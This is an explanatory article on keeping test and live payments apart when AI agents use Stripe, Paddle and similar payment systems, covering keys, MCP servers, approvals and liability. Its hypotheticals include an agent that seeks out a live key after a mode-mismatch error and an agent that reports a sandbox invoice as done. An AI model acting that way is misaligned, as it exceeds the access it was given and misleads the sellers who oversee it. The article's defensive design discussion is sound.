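# Keeping test payments and real payments apart when AI agents handle money

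## How test and live payments work, and how agents come to make them

Companies that process payments for online sellers normally offer two modes. In live mode, a request to charge a card takes money from the cardholder. In test mode, the same request returns a simulated result and no money moves, so sellers can try out their software before customers use it. For a long time, it was mostly programmers who chose the mode. AI agents, programs in which a language model picks the next action and carries it out with little or no supervision, now write payment code, issue refunds and shop with real cards. A payment can therefore happen in the wrong mode without any person having chosen it.

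### A $40 order

Suppose a customer uses a credit card to buy a $40 desk lamp from an online shop. The shop uses Stripe, a large payment company. Stripe's *Card authorization explained* lists four parties to the payment: the cardholder, the business, the issuer (the bank that gave the customer the card) and the acquirer (the institution that handles card payments for the business, a role Stripe can fill itself). Card networks such as Visa and Mastercard carry messages between the acquirer and the issuer.

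When the customer presses the pay button, the shop's software sends a request with the amount and the card details. The acquirer passes it through the card network to the issuer, which checks that the card is valid and the account has $40 of funds or credit. The issuer sends back an approval code or an error code, usually within a few seconds. In this step, called authorization, the issuer places a hold on the $40, which lowers what the customer can spend elsewhere, but no money moves. For an online purchase, the hold typically lasts seven days, according to Stripe's *Place a hold on a payment method*.

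Capturing a payment means claiming the held money. A seller can capture at once, or wait until it knows the final total, as hotels and grocery apps do. It can also capture less than it reserved. If it captures only $30 for the lamp, the other $10 becomes available to the customer again. If it captures nothing before the hold expires, the customer regains access to the full $40 and Stripe marks the payment as canceled.

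The OCC's *Merchant Processing* (2014), a handbook from the regulator of US national banks, describes how settlement moves the money. The issuer pays the card network's settlement bank over Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's real-time transfer system, and the settlement bank pays the acquirer the same way. The acquirer then usually pays the seller through the Automated Clearing House, a network that processes transfers in batches. The issuer pays one net sum for all its transactions, so the lamp's $40 isn't transferred separately between the banks.

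Stripe's current form of test mode is the sandbox, an isolated environment with its own data and keys. A developer who wants to rehearse the lamp order enters the card number 4242 4242 4242 4242, which, as Stripe's *Test your integration* explains, simulates a successful Visa charge. Other numbers simulate declines and disputes. Stripe's *Testing use cases* gives the results that a developer should expect at each stage, and the comparison with a real order comes out roughly like this:

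| Step | Live mode | Stripe sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The shop's software sends $40 and a real card | The same software sends $40 and a test card |
| Authorization | The issuer checks the account and holds $40 | Stripe returns an approval or a decline; no issuer takes part |
| Capture | The seller claims the $40 | The payment's status changes to "succeeded" |
| Settlement | Banks transfer the money | No bank transfers anything |
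| Payout to the seller's bank account | Stripe sends the money | Stripe simulates a success or a failure |
| Refund or dispute | Money goes back to the customer | Stripe simulates the outcome |

The sandbox also does not email customers by default, and Stripe's identity-checking product performs no checks there. Objects from one mode cannot be used in the other. For example, a product created in a sandbox cannot be part of a live payment, and a sandbox cannot access the record of a live payment. An agent that tried to refund the real lamp order from a sandbox would get an error.

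The keys that a seller's code uses determine whether it makes test or live payments. Stripe warns that having a sandbox open in the Dashboard, the website where sellers manage their accounts, has no effect on the code. A developer can therefore look at test data in one window while a program in another charges real cards.

### Keys, tools and agents

An API (application programming interface) is the set of requests that one program can send to another company's service. An API key is a secret string sent with each request to identify the account making it. At Stripe, the key also determines whether the request runs in test or live mode.

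A language model by itself only produces text. To let it act, an application gives the model a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it needs. A tool call is a structured request from the model to run one of these tools with particular inputs. An MCP server is a program that offers tools in a standard format, the Model Context Protocol. The protocol's *Architecture overview* gives an example in which a server lists a tool called weather_current, the application calls it with the location San Francisco, and the server returns a temperature of 68°F. A payment company's server can work the same way, with a tool that creates a refund.

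The Model Context Protocol's page on tools calls them "model-controlled" because the model can find and use them without a person picking them out. The protocol also recommends that a human always be able to deny a call and that applications ask for confirmation before sensitive operations. These are only recommendations, so an application that lets an agent issue refunds without asking can still conform to the protocol. Remote servers can also accept an API key or similar credential through ordinary web request authentication rather than through the tool's inputs. The refund call that a model writes may then be identical in test mode and live mode.

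### Working for a seller and working for a buyer

An agent that works for a seller uses the seller's keys, or a connection set up with them. It might refund the $40 after a complaint about the lamp, send invoices, or start payouts. It might also write the integration code, the part of the shop's software that talks to Stripe. A coding agent can do damage without requesting a payment. If it puts the wrong key into the shop's settings, every later order goes through in the wrong mode.

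An agent shopping for a buyer pays at checkout with a card or a digital wallet. In September 2026 Mastercard began letting cardholders give an agent a virtual card, which is a real card number with no physical card. Sataua (2026), in *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout*, reports that the cardholder can limit the agent's spending, restrict it to certain retailers or require approval before checkout. By then Muse, Meta's personal agent, could find products and go through a checkout, but it left the final approval to the user. Businesses can use such agents too. Roberts (2026), in *AI agents are shopping like never before*, describes a Mastercard video in which a granola bar maker gives an agent $400 to build and run an advertising campaign.

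It is hard to judge from the card companies' statements how much money agents already spend this way. Mastercard's head of product told Roberts that the industry was at "a bit of a turning point", and credited mass-market agents such as Muse and OpenAI's Dots. Some weeks earlier, Visa's chief executive, Ryan McInerney, was more cautious, as reported in PYMNTS's *Visa CEO Says AI Shopping Has Arrived but Agentic Payments Haven't* (2026). A survey that Sataua cites fits McInerney's view better. Only 7% of US and UK fashion shoppers said they would let an AI assistant buy without approval under conditions set in advance. The survey measured willingness among one group of shoppers, so actual use may be higher or lower.

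### Crossing to live and crossing to test

An error about the mode can go in either direction. Crossing to live means a real payment or account change happens where somebody intended a simulated one. For example, a developer asks an agent to check that the shop's refund function works, the agent uses a live key, and a real customer gets $40 back for a lamp they still have. The seller bears the loss.

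A buyer's agent can also make a real payment during a test. For example, a developer might give a shopping agent a personal credit card to see whether it can reach the checkout, and the agent might buy a lamp. US law caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorized use at $50, but the cap probably doesn't apply here. The federal rule, published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) as *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions*, treats use as unauthorized only if the user has no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder gets no benefit. The official commentary adds that a cardholder who gives the card to a family member or coworker is liable even when that person exceeds the authority given, until the cardholder tells the card company that the permission has ended.

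The commentary concerns people, but the law firm Goodwin extends the reasoning to software in *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026). It says that a user who gives credentials to a third party, "human or AI", is responsible to the bank for what the third party does with them, unless the bank had notice that the user had withdrawn permission or the bank broke its own security procedures. For credit cards, the firm says only that the standard "arguably" covers an agent that exceeds its actual authority. It considers the dispute between the user and the company that supplies the agent unsettled, because the answer depends on what the user said, what the agent understood and what records exist. A record that the user told the agent "this is only a test" could help the user in such a dispute. Mastercard has a system for such records, Verifiable Intent, but when Fortune asked who would be responsible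 for a wrong purchase, the company pointed to the record and, as Sataua notes, did not name anyone.

Crossing to test is the opposite error, in which a simulated payment takes place where somebody intended a real one. Suppose the shop sends a customer the lamp and tells an agent to invoice the $40. The agent creates the invoice in a sandbox, gets a normal-looking response and reports that the job is done. The sandbox doesn't email the invoice, so the customer never sees a bill and the shop is $40 short until someone notices. If a shop opens to the public with a test key, its checkout cannot take real cards. Honest customers cannot pay, while anyone who enters the published test card number may get an order that the shop's software treats as paid.

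The seller bears most of the losses when a payment that should be real is made in test mode. A buyer whose agent orders a lamp from a test shop by mistake loses only time, unless the purchase was urgent. This error may also take longer to discover than a mistaken real charge, which appears on a card statement, because the simulated payment appears nowhere outside the sandbox.

### What can be undone

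The cheapest way to undo a mistaken payment is to cancel, or void, it before capture. According to Stripe's *Refund and cancel payments*, this costs nothing, and the hold on the customer's money goes away. A shop that waits a few hours between authorization and capture therefore has that long to catch an agent's mistake for free.

To undo a payment that has succeeded, the seller has to refund it. A refund can cover all or part of the $40 and can go only to the original payment method. The customer sees the credit about 5 to 10 business days later, and Stripe keeps its processing fee from the original sale. A refund made soon after the charge may be processed as a reversal, which removes the charge from the customer's statement.

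A mistaken refund is harder to take back than a mistaken charge. According to Stripe's *Canceling a refund*, sellers have "a very short window" to cancel a refund, and for card refunds they must use the Dashboard. They cannot cancel a refund that went through as a reversal. An agent with only API access can therefore send the $40 to the customer but cannot recall it; a person has to log in and cancel the refund quickly. Once the window closes, the seller can ask the customer to pay again but may not get the money back.

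A customer who cannot get a refund from the seller can dispute the charge with the card issuer. According to the OCC, a credit card issuer posts a temporary credit to the customer's account, asks the seller for documents, and, if it sides with the customer, takes the money from the seller through a charge-back. US rules give the customer 60 days from receipt of the statement to report the problem, and the card network may allow longer. Stripe takes $40 plus a fee from the seller when a dispute opens, and returns only the $40 if the seller wins. Goodwin adds that sellers with many charge-backs risk penalties or the loss of their payment processor. An agent that charged several hundred real customers during a supposed test could therefore expose the seller to those risks as well as the loss of the money charged.

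The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* explains that users may also be able to avoid a contract under the US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act if the system gave them no way to prevent or correct errors before the purchase. Companies cannot remove this right through their terms of service, so many add confirmation prompts, alerts or purchase limits.

Some transfers have no such remedies. Goodwin writes that a payment order for a US wire transfer generally binds the customer, even if it was unauthorized, as long as the bank followed an agreed and commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith. Stablecoins, digital tokens that keep a fixed value against a currency such as the dollar, can pass directly from one wallet to another with no card issuer to handle a dispute. If an agent sends $40 that way by mistake, the payer depends on the recipient to send it back.

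### Four questions about any payment system

The chance of either error depends on details that vary from one payment system to the next. Four questions bring them out:

1. What marks the payment as test or live?
2. Who checks the mark: the payment company, the card issuer, the seller, the agent's own software, or nobody?
3. What happens when the mark does not match the rest of the request, for instance when real card details arrive with a test key?
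4. What can still cross, even when every check works as its designers intended?

The mark that shows whether a payment is test or live may be the API key sent with the request, the web address that receives it, or the account in which the payment takes place. It can also be a card number, such as 4242 4242 4242 4242, which is used for test payments. In systems where users sign a digital permission for the agent, which one protocol calls a mandate, the mark might be in the signature or the signed text. With stablecoins, the mark is the network, because blockchains have test networks whose tokens are worthless by design. The agent's own belief about whether it is in a test or live environment may also serve as a mark, and it can determine whether the agent tries to pay at all.

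## Stripe: keys that decide whether money moves

According to Stripe's *API Reference*, the API key sent with a request determines whether the request runs in live mode or in a sandbox. Both kinds of request go to the same web address, and a payment request has no separate field for the mode. Whoever picks the key therefore also picks the mode, even if they only meant to get the code running.

### What a key's prefix shows

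Every Stripe key starts with a short readable prefix. A single account has three main types of key, which Stripe's *API keys* lists with a test and a live version of each:

| Key type | In a sandbox | In live mode | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishable | pk_test_ | pk_live_ | Identify the account and turn card details into a record that the seller's server can charge |
| Restricted | rk_test_ | rk_live_ | Only what the account's owner has permitted |
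| Secret | sk_test_ | sk_live_ | Anything the API allows |

A publishable key is in the shop's web page, where any visitor can read it. This is safe because the key cannot create a charge or read account data. Restricted and secret keys must stay on the seller's server. According to Stripe's *Restricted API keys*, any person, agent or system with a secret key can do anything in the account, including issuing refunds and triggering payouts.

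The key's prefix lets a program check the mode before sending a request. A test program can read the first eight characters of its key and stop if they are sk_live_ or rk_live_. An agent can do the same if it can see the key, but a tool connection may hide the key from the model.

A test prefix does not show which sandbox the key belongs to. A seller can have five general sandboxes as well as an older one, and their keys all start the same way. An agent with the wrong test key moves no money, but it may change test data that a colleague depends on.

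Organization keys do not follow this pattern. A business with several Stripe accounts can group them into an organization and use one key across all of them. These keys support both sandboxes and live mode, but Stripe's *Organization API keys* lists a single prefix for them, sk_org, with no test or live version. Each request must also include a Stripe-Context header naming the account it affects. The account IDs in Stripe's examples start with acct_ and do not show the mode either.

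The documentation does not make clear whether one organization key can reach both live accounts and sandboxes. A business can create an organization sandbox, which Stripe's *Manage organization sandboxes* shows as a separate branch from the live accounts. A key made in that sandbox may work only there. Either way, a program that blocks only keys with "live" in the prefix would let every organization key through. A program that accepts only the known test prefixes is safer.

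### The $40 order with each key

Suppose the shop takes the lamp order first in a sandbox and then for real. In both cases, the payment form in the customer's browser uses the publishable key to send the card details to Stripe. Stripe returns the ID of a PaymentMethod, its record of a way to pay. The shop's server then creates a PaymentIntent, the record of the payment itself. With Stripe's PHP library, the server's code might look like this:

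```php
$stripe = new \Stripe\StripeClient(getenv('STRIPE_KEY'));

$payment = $stripe->paymentIntents->create([
  'amount' => 4000,
  'currency' => 'usd',
  'payment_method_types' => ['card'],
  'payment_method' => $paymentMethodId,
  'confirm' => true,
]);
```

The amount is 4000 because Stripe counts in the currency's smallest unit, here cents. Setting "confirm" to true creates the payment and attempts it in one call, as Stripe's *Create a PaymentIntent* explains. The first line reads the key from the server's settings, where the shop saved it as STRIPE_KEY, so a programmer or agent reading this code cannot tell whether it will charge anybody.

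The responses also look much alike:

| | With a test key | With a live key |
|---|---|---|
| Server code | As above | As above |
| Card | 4242 4242 4242 4242 | The customer's own card |
| Payment's ID | Starts with pi_ | Starts with pi_ |
| Amount and currency | 4000, usd | 4000, usd |
| Status after success | succeeded | succeeded |
| livemode | false | true |
| Customer's money | Untouched | $40 charged |

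The two payments have different IDs, but the IDs don't show the mode. The livemode field does. *Class: Stripe::PaymentIntent*, a page of documentation for Stripe's Ruby library, defines it as true for objects in live mode and false for objects in test mode. An agent that reads only the status would report success in both cases.

Stripe returns livemode in the response, so a program can use it to detect a mistaken charge but not to prevent one. If the shop captures payments later, the first response has the status "requires_capture", and a program that finds livemode unexpectedly true can still cancel the payment at no cost. A program could also start by retrieving an existing payment and checking the field there, since reading a record moves no money.

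Stripe's *Testing* recommends that automated tests use a ready-made PaymentMethod, pm_card_visa, instead of the 4242 card number, because code containing card numbers might not comply with the card industry's security standard when the shop goes live. The name also makes a test script's purpose clear to anyone who reads it.

### When the key and the request do not match

If a developer sets up a price for the lamp in a sandbox and copies the price's ID into the live shop, Stripe refuses the request. A user of Zapier, a service that connects apps, posted the error message in *Zapier incorrectly thinks I'm using a "live mode" Stripe Key* (2026). The message starts with "No such price" and the ID, followed by "a similar object exists in test mode, but a live mode key was used". When a test key is used with a live object, the two modes are swapped in the message.

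Stripe's *Error codes* lists two codes that fit this case. `livemode_mismatch` is for a key, request or object used outside its own mode, and `resource_missing` is for an invalid ID. Stripe does not specify which code comes with the longer message, so software should handle both.

An agent can see from the message what went wrong, but it could respond in two ways. Suppose an agent with a test key tries to refund the real lamp order. It could conclude that it should be using a test payment, or it could look for a live key to make the refund work. If the task was a test, using a live key would turn a harmless error into a real refund.

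Stripe also checks whether the card matches the mode. If somebody enters the test card 4242 4242 4242 4242 at the live checkout, Stripe declines the payment with the code testmode_decline and says the customer must use a genuine card. The shop receives no money, but because no payment succeeds, it also has no reason to ship the lamp.

A real card also fails in a sandbox. Stoddart's *Troubleshooting*, a help page for bike rental software, quotes the message "Your request was in test mode, but used a non test (live) card." Stoddart says it appears when a customer with a saved test card makes a live payment. But the wording suggests that a test key was still in use, which fits Stripe's rule that sandboxes cannot accept real payment methods.

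A shop that has replaced only one of its keys should run into these checks too. If the web page still has pk_test_ while the server has sk_live_, the browser creates a test PaymentMethod that the server's live key cannot use. Customers can't pay, but nobody is charged by mistake. Stripe also rejects a new seller's live charges, with the code testmode_charges_only, until the seller has set up the account for real payments.

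All these checks detect conflicts between parts of a request, so they cannot catch a request whose parts all match but are in the wrong mode. If an agent that should only be testing refunds uses a live key on the real lamp order, the key, the payment and the card are all live, so Stripe returns no mismatch error. Stripe also returns no mismatch error when an agent mistakenly uses a test key to invoice a new test customer.

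Even the protection against copied IDs can disappear when sellers choose the IDs. Stripe generates most IDs, but sellers can choose some, such as coupon IDs. Halvorsen (2017), in *No such SKU when sku exists in both production and test*, described a shop that had the same SKU, or product code, in both modes. If a shop uses the coupon ID SPRING in both modes, a request to change that coupon can succeed with either key.

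Stripe also notes that its Services Agreement prohibits testing in live mode with real payment details. A developer who buys the lamp with a personal card to see whether the live checkout works breaks this rule, but the payment would probably still go through because the request looks like any other order.

### Legacy test mode and general sandboxes

Every Stripe sandbox keeps test payments separate from live ones, but the original test mode shares some settings with the live account. Stripe calls this mode the "legacy test mode sandbox" and recommends general sandboxes for new integrations. The legacy sandbox remains for older integrations that depend on it and for features that general sandboxes don't support.

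| | Legacy test mode sandbox | General sandboxes |
|---|---|---|
| Number | One | Up to five |
| Settings | Some shared with live mode | Separate for each sandbox |
| Access | All users have the same roles as in live mode | Only administrators by default; the seller can invite others |
| Deletion | Not possible | Possible |
| Test card numbers | Same | Same |

Suppose the lamp shop still uses the legacy sandbox, and its owner asks an agent to try out a new account setting "in test". The agent opens the Dashboard in a browser, switches to the legacy sandbox and changes the setting. If the live account shares that setting, it changes there too, even though no payment was made. The mismatch errors described above don't prevent this because the agent changed the setting through the Dashboard.

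On many Dashboard pages, Stripe shows a warning and disables the live settings, and any setting that remains enabled is safe to change. If a page has neither this warning nor a test data banner, Stripe tells users to assume that changes also affect live mode. An agent that works through the Dashboard would need to know this rule, because it might otherwise assume that a page without a warning is safe to change.

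A general sandbox avoids the problem. It can start with a copy of the live account's settings, but later changes to either account's settings do not affect the other. On its developer blog, Stripe describes such a sandbox as a completely isolated account that can never reach the production account or move real money.

General sandboxes also make it easier to limit an agent's access. A login for the legacy sandbox comes with the same role in live mode, so an agent that uses a tester's login can switch to the real account. A seller can instead invite a user only to a general sandbox. Stripe recommends separate sandboxes for developers' own work and for automated tests, so that the tests don't alter anyone's settings or data.

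The mode shown in the Dashboard does not affect the shop's code, whichever kind of sandbox is open, so an agent cannot tell from the screen which key a script will use. Someone may also switch the Dashboard to live mode and wrongly assume that the shop has gone live.

### What limits a live key

Some programs have to use a live key, and Stripe offers several ways to limit the damage they can do. The most direct is a restricted key. For each type of resource, such as customers or disputes, the owner chooses no access, read access or write access, which includes reading. Stripe's *API permissions reference* lists which permission each request needs. For example, an agent that prepares sales reports needs charge_read to look up the lamp charge, but it would need charge_write to capture a charge.

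If the agent tries something the key does not permit, Stripe returns a 403 status code. Stripe recommends restricted keys over secret keys, especially for AI agents. An owner can also tag a restricted key as an agent key so that a person has to approve sensitive actions.

Restricted permissions do not prevent every mistake by an agent that needs write access. They limit the type of resource and the kind of access, not the amount, so a key that can capture a $40 payment can also capture a $4,000 one. They also do not affect whether the agent thinks it is running a test. Stripe blocks some requests when it detects unusual money movement, but a seller can turn this detection off, and a single $40 refund would probably not look unusual.

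An access policy limits where a key works. In its simplest form, the owner lists the IP addresses of the shop's servers. If a request with that key comes from any other address, Stripe blocks it and notifies the owner. A coding agent on a developer's laptop could then find the live key in a file but couldn't use it to charge anyone.

Sellers whose server addresses change can use a broader policy based on country and autonomous system number (ASN), which identifies the network of a large operator such as a cloud company. Stripe's example allows requests from Amazon's network in the United States and blocks those that come through Tor, a service that hides a user's location. This policy keeps out most strangers, but it can't separate tests from real payments if the shop runs both its test and live servers at Amazon in the United States, because it allows requests from both. A list of exact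 addresses separates them better, provided the two servers have different addresses.

Stripe also makes live secret keys harder to copy. When an owner creates a secret key in live mode, the Dashboard shows it only once. This limit doesn't apply to live keys that Stripe generates, such as the default secret key, or to sandbox keys, which are always visible. An agent browsing the Dashboard can therefore copy a test key at any time but often won't find a live key to copy.

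The shop's software still has to be able to read the live key. Stripe recommends keeping the key in a secrets vault, a service that stores passwords and keys and controls who can read them. If the shop's platform doesn't have one, Stripe suggests environment variables, which are settings the server passes to its programs. An agent that can run commands on that server can often read these variables too.

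Another option is to store no long-lived key. Stripe's *Authentication* explains that a service can exchange an identity token from its cloud provider for a Stripe access token that expires after one hour. This leaves no permanent key for an agent to find in an old file, although an agent running inside the service may still be able to request a token.

If nobody has used a key for transfers, payouts or changes to payout destinations in more than 180 days, Stripe may block the key from those actions until the owner restores its access. This limit does not cover ordinary charges or refunds, so a forgotten live key could still be used to refund the lamp.

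An owner who discovers that an agent has been using the wrong live key can replace the key. Stripe lets the old and new keys both work for up to seven days to avoid interruptions, so the owner has to choose immediate expiry to stop the agent right away. This also cuts off any other program that still uses the old key.

### Who chooses the key

With a test key from a general sandbox, an agent can create payments, issue refunds and simulate payouts without any customer gaining or losing money, whether or not the agent understands that it is in a test. The same is true of payments in the legacy sandbox, but there the seller also has to watch for shared settings.

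A test key doesn't protect against making a test payment when a real one was intended, because the simulated result looks like success. Stripe includes a sample test key in the examples in its documentation so that readers can run them immediately. An agent that copies an example without replacing the key could get a convincing response without touching the seller's account.

A live key selects live mode just as reliably, which makes it dangerous during a test. Stripe can check whether the key is valid, what it permits and where the request comes from, but it cannot tell from an ordinary request whether the person who gave the agent its task wanted a test. The seller has to choose between test and live mode when putting a key into the program's settings.

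To go live with Stripe, a seller replaces the publishable key in the web page and the restricted or secret key in the server's settings, and updates the separate secrets that the server uses to verify Stripe's notifications. The rest of the payment code can stay the same. Stripe advises sellers to test a restricted key's permissions in a sandbox and then create a separate live key with the same permissions.

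Stripe's software libraries also let a program use a different key for each request, which Stripe recommends for platforms that handle many accounts. A program with both a test key and a live key could therefore switch modes from one request to the next. Checking the key at startup would miss this, so the program would have to check the key's prefix before each request.

The most reliable way to prevent software from using the wrong key is to give it access to only one. Stripe's developer blog describes how sellers that host their software at Amazon can do this. The seller uses separate Amazon accounts for testing and production and saves the Stripe keys in Amazon's secrets vault. Access rules stop the test account from reading the live key and the production account from reading the sandbox key. Both accounts run the same code, and a mistake in that code can't cause it to use the wrong key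 because the account has no access to it.

Stripe's *Best practices for managing secret API keys* also advises sellers to review their request logs to make sure developers aren't using live keys where a sandbox key would do. The logs show the requests made with each key, but the reviewer still has to know which ones were supposed to be tests.

These arrangements work for an agent only if it has the same limits as the software. An agent that runs inside the test account can read only the sandbox key. If a developer gives it a login that covers both Amazon accounts, it can read both keys and choose whether to make test or real payments.

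## Agents connected to both modes: the Stripe and Paddle MCP servers

Paddle, which handles billing for software sellers, and Stripe both run official MCP servers that let an agent reach test and live data in the same conversation. The model then has to work out which data the user means.

### Paddle: two servers and a prompt that picks one

Paddle runs separate MCP servers for sandbox and live accounts, at different web addresses. Each server accepts only keys for its own environment, so using the wrong key results in a failed login. If a seller connects only the sandbox server, an agent that misreads its task still cannot reach a real customer through that server.

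But Paddle recommends connecting both servers, under the names paddle-sandbox and paddle-live. Its plugin for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, sets up both, as Paddle's *Build with Claude Code* explains. The agent then has two parallel sets of tools, and Paddle tells users to name the environment in their prompts. "Create a product in sandbox" should send the agent to one server, and the same request with "in live" should send it to the other. The address and the key still determine the mode of each request, but the model chooses the address based on the wording of the prompt.

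Suppose a company sells a lighting-design app through Paddle for $40 a month. Its developer has connected both servers, with permission to make changes on each, and has spent the morning testing cancellations on made-up customers. Then a colleague in support says a customer called Dana wants to leave. The developer types, "Cancel Dana's subscription and check that her access ends."

| What the agent does | If the developer meant a test | If the developer meant the real Dana |
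|---|---|---|
| Cancels in paddle-sandbox | Correct | Dana keeps paying $40 a month |
| Cancels in paddle-live | A real customer loses her subscription | Correct |
| Asks which one | A few seconds lost | A few seconds lost |

The clues conflict. The morning's work was all in the sandbox, and "check that" sounds like a test, but naming a customer suggests a real account. Searching for Dana may also mislead the agent. If one of the made-up customers is also called Dana, the agent finds her in the sandbox, cancels her test subscription and reports success. If the sandbox has no Dana, the agent may take the empty result as a reason to try the live server.

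Paddle partly addresses this by suggesting that developers add a rule to CLAUDE.md, a file of project instructions that Claude Code reads at the start of every session. Under this rule, the agent uses the sandbox by default and calls the live server only when the prompt explicitly mentions live, production or real customer data. The developer's sentence has none of those words, and the agent can find out whether "Dana" counts as real customer data only by looking in the live account. An agent that follows the rule strictly will therefore cancel in the sandbox. In doubtful cases, the rule prevents mistaken changes to live data but can cause mistaken changes to test data. That is usually preferable, but in this case Dana would continue to be charged.

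The same file has an instruction for the agent to ask for confirmation before canceling subscriptions. This would help only if the agent specifies the environment when it asks, because a user would answer yes to "Shall I cancel Dana's subscription?" whether the subscription was test or live.

It is also unclear whether a mention of live mode applies to later prompts. Suppose a developer writes "using paddle-live, find last month's failed payments" and then "now make a 50% discount code". Under a strict reading, the agent would create the code in the sandbox because the second prompt doesn't name an environment, but a colleague would probably assume the code was for real customers. Paddle's advice to start each prompt with the server's name avoids this problem if people remember to follow it.

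### What restrains an agent on Paddle's live server

The most useful protection dates from August 2026, when Paddle (2026) began letting users connect the live server through OAuth, a login method. The user approves access in a browser and the application receives a token, so there is no key to copy. A live connection made this way can only read data until someone grants it more access in the dashboard. With that default, the agent could have found the real Dana but not canceled her subscription.

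The sandbox server doesn't support OAuth. It takes a key whose permissions the seller chooses, so a typical setup lets the agent change test data but only read live data. However, the read-only default doesn't cover live API keys, which Paddle still accepts and which were the only way to connect before August. Paddle also doesn't say that write access granted for a particular job ends automatically, so it probably lasts until somebody removes it.

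Paddle does little to stop an agent once it can write to the live account. Paddle states that its server "doesn't gate destructive operations". The server labels such operations as destructive and attaches a warning to the response, but Paddle does not guarantee that agents will follow the warning. The warning may also arrive after the code has already run.

Paddle therefore recommends approval in the client, the application the agent runs in. In "ask permission" mode, a person sees each action before it happens. In "auto" mode, the agent decides whether to take a destructive action, based on the prompt and the conversation. "Auto" mode adds little protection against confusing test and live modes. An agent that has misread the sentence about Dana as a request for a live cancellation will probably also conclude from it that the user wants the cancellation to go ahead.

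Approving tool calls also takes some care. When Paddle (2026) moved its servers online in May, it replaced a long list of tools with three: one to search for API methods, one to report a missing feature, and one called `execute`, which runs JavaScript that can chain several API calls. A person who approves one `execute` call may be approving one cancellation or fifty, and has to read the code to know which. Sellers cannot filter the hosted server's tools, so they have to limit what `execute` can do by restricting the connection's permissions.

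### Stripe: one server and two inputs

Stripe's MCP server has a single address. According to Stripe's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, a user who connects through OAuth can use a consent page to grant access to one or more live accounts or sandboxes, with different permissions for each. One approval can therefore give an agent read access to the lamp shop's live account and write access to two sandboxes.

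Stripe does not explain on that page how a tool call then selects one of these environments. The answer is in the tool definitions, the descriptions that the server gives to the agent. Scalekit, a company that connects agents to other firms' services, reproduces them for connections made through OAuth. Every tool that works on an account requires two inputs, and the model fills in both. `stripe_context` identifies the account, and `livemode` is true for live mode and false for a sandbox. A call to refund the $40 lamp might look like this, with made-up IDs:

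```json
{
  "stripe_api_operation_id": "PostRefunds",
  "stripe_context": "acct_123",
  "livemode": true,
  "parameters": {
    "payment_intent": "pi_456",
    "amount": 4000
  }
}
```

The agent gets the account and its mode from another tool, which lists everything the user has approved. In that tool's description, Stripe tells the agent to ask the user which account to use, unless the user has already said, and to warn the user before switching between test and live mode. As with Paddle's warnings, nothing guarantees that the model follows these instructions.

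The two inputs have to match, which should stop an agent that intends a test and writes `false` but passes the live account by mistake, although the definitions do not describe the error. The check cannot catch an agent that copies both values from the wrong line of the list, because those values match each other. A refund sent to a sandbox by mistake faces another obstacle, because the sandbox has no record of the real lamp order. An agent can more easily create a new coupon or invoice in the wrong place, because it refers to fewer existing records.

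Requiring `livemode` also lets a person who reviews the call before it runs see which mode it uses, which they can't do with the PHP code in the lamp shop's server. However, only one word in a long list of parameters distinguishes a test refund from a real one.

An agent that connects with a key has less to decide. Stripe treats an agent key like any other restricted key for authentication, so a key from a sandbox should keep the agent in that sandbox. Flex, another payment company, describes the same trade-off openly. With a key, the mode is fixed for as long as the key exists, which Flex calls "hard to get wrong". With OAuth, the same user has access to both modes, so every tool needs an input for the mode. The various designs differ most in what happens when nobody has said which mode to use:

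| Connection | What sets the mode | If the prompt names no mode |
|---|---|---|
| Paddle, both servers | The model's choice of server | Sandbox, if the agent follows the suggested rule |
| Stripe, OAuth | The account and `livemode`, which the model fills in | The agent should ask |
| Stripe, agent key | The key | The key's own mode |
| Flex, OAuth | An input called `api_test_mode` | Live for reading; for changes, the model has to state a mode |
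| Flex, API key | The key | The key's own mode |

Flex blocks a change if the call leaves out the mode. An omission therefore can't cause a change in live mode, but the model can fill in the mode itself, so the user may still not have chosen it. Stripe's command-line tool has a more cautious default. According to Stripe's *Switch context*, a developer who switches to an account by its ID gets a sandbox unless the command includes `--live`.

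One of Stripe's tools does not keep test and live modes separate. It can start an application for Atlas, Stripe's service for setting up US companies. According to Scalekit's copy of the tool's definition, an agent can call the "create" action from a sandbox, but the new Stripe account "is always a live account". An agent trying out every tool in a sandbox could therefore create a real Stripe account even with `livemode` set to false. The damage is limited because the user has to sign, pay and submit the application in the Dashboard. But repeating the call can create another application, so the definition includes an instruction not to retry after a timeout.

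### Which actions wait for a person

Stripe has two ways of requiring a person to approve an agent's actions, and which one applies depends on how the agent connected. An agent that connects through OAuth acts on behalf of a user. For certain actions, Stripe gives the agent a link that the user must open to approve the request in the Dashboard within 24 hours. The agent receives an approval token, and the user then has to tell the agent to try again. According to Scalekit, the retry must have exactly the same parameters as the original call, so an agent cannot get approval for a $40 refund and then send $400.

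An agent key works without a user present. To create one, the seller makes a restricted key and chooses "Authorizing agent access to your account" as its purpose. Stripe's *Set up two-party approvals* describes the approval rules that come with the key. When the agent tries an action that a rule covers, Stripe returns an `approval_required` error and sends a request to the reviewers named in the rule. If one of them approves, Stripe completes the action automatically. If nobody does within 14 days, the request expires.

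The two systems cover different actions:

| Action | OAuth connection | Agent key with the default rules |
|---|---|---|
| Create a refund | The user confirms | A reviewer approves |
| Send money or convert currency | The user confirms | A reviewer approves |
| Cancel a subscription | No standard confirmation | A reviewer approves |
| Create a subscription | No standard confirmation | No default rule, but the seller can add one |
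| Change a price or a coupon | No standard confirmation | Not an action that rules can cover |

Under Stripe's default rules, an agent that mistakes the live account for a sandbox has to wait for a reviewer before issuing a refund, but not before creating a subscription, which can charge a customer's saved card. A seller can fill some of these gaps by adding rules for creating payments and changing bank accounts. Rules can apply only above a certain amount or when requests come too quickly, and they can block an action outright instead of sending it to a reviewer. Stripe says its default rules cover account configuration changes, but its list of default rules doesn't include any for them, so a seller who relies on that protection should check the settings. Administrators can also edit or delete the default rules.

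A user's confirmation is more likely than a reviewer's approval to catch a mistake about the mode, because the user is often the person who asked for the refund and knows whether it was supposed to be a test. A reviewer may see only an ordinary-looking request from an agent to refund $40 to a customer. Stripe lets the agent's software attach a reason to the request, which could reveal the mistake if, for example, the reason given for a live refund is "checking that refunds work".

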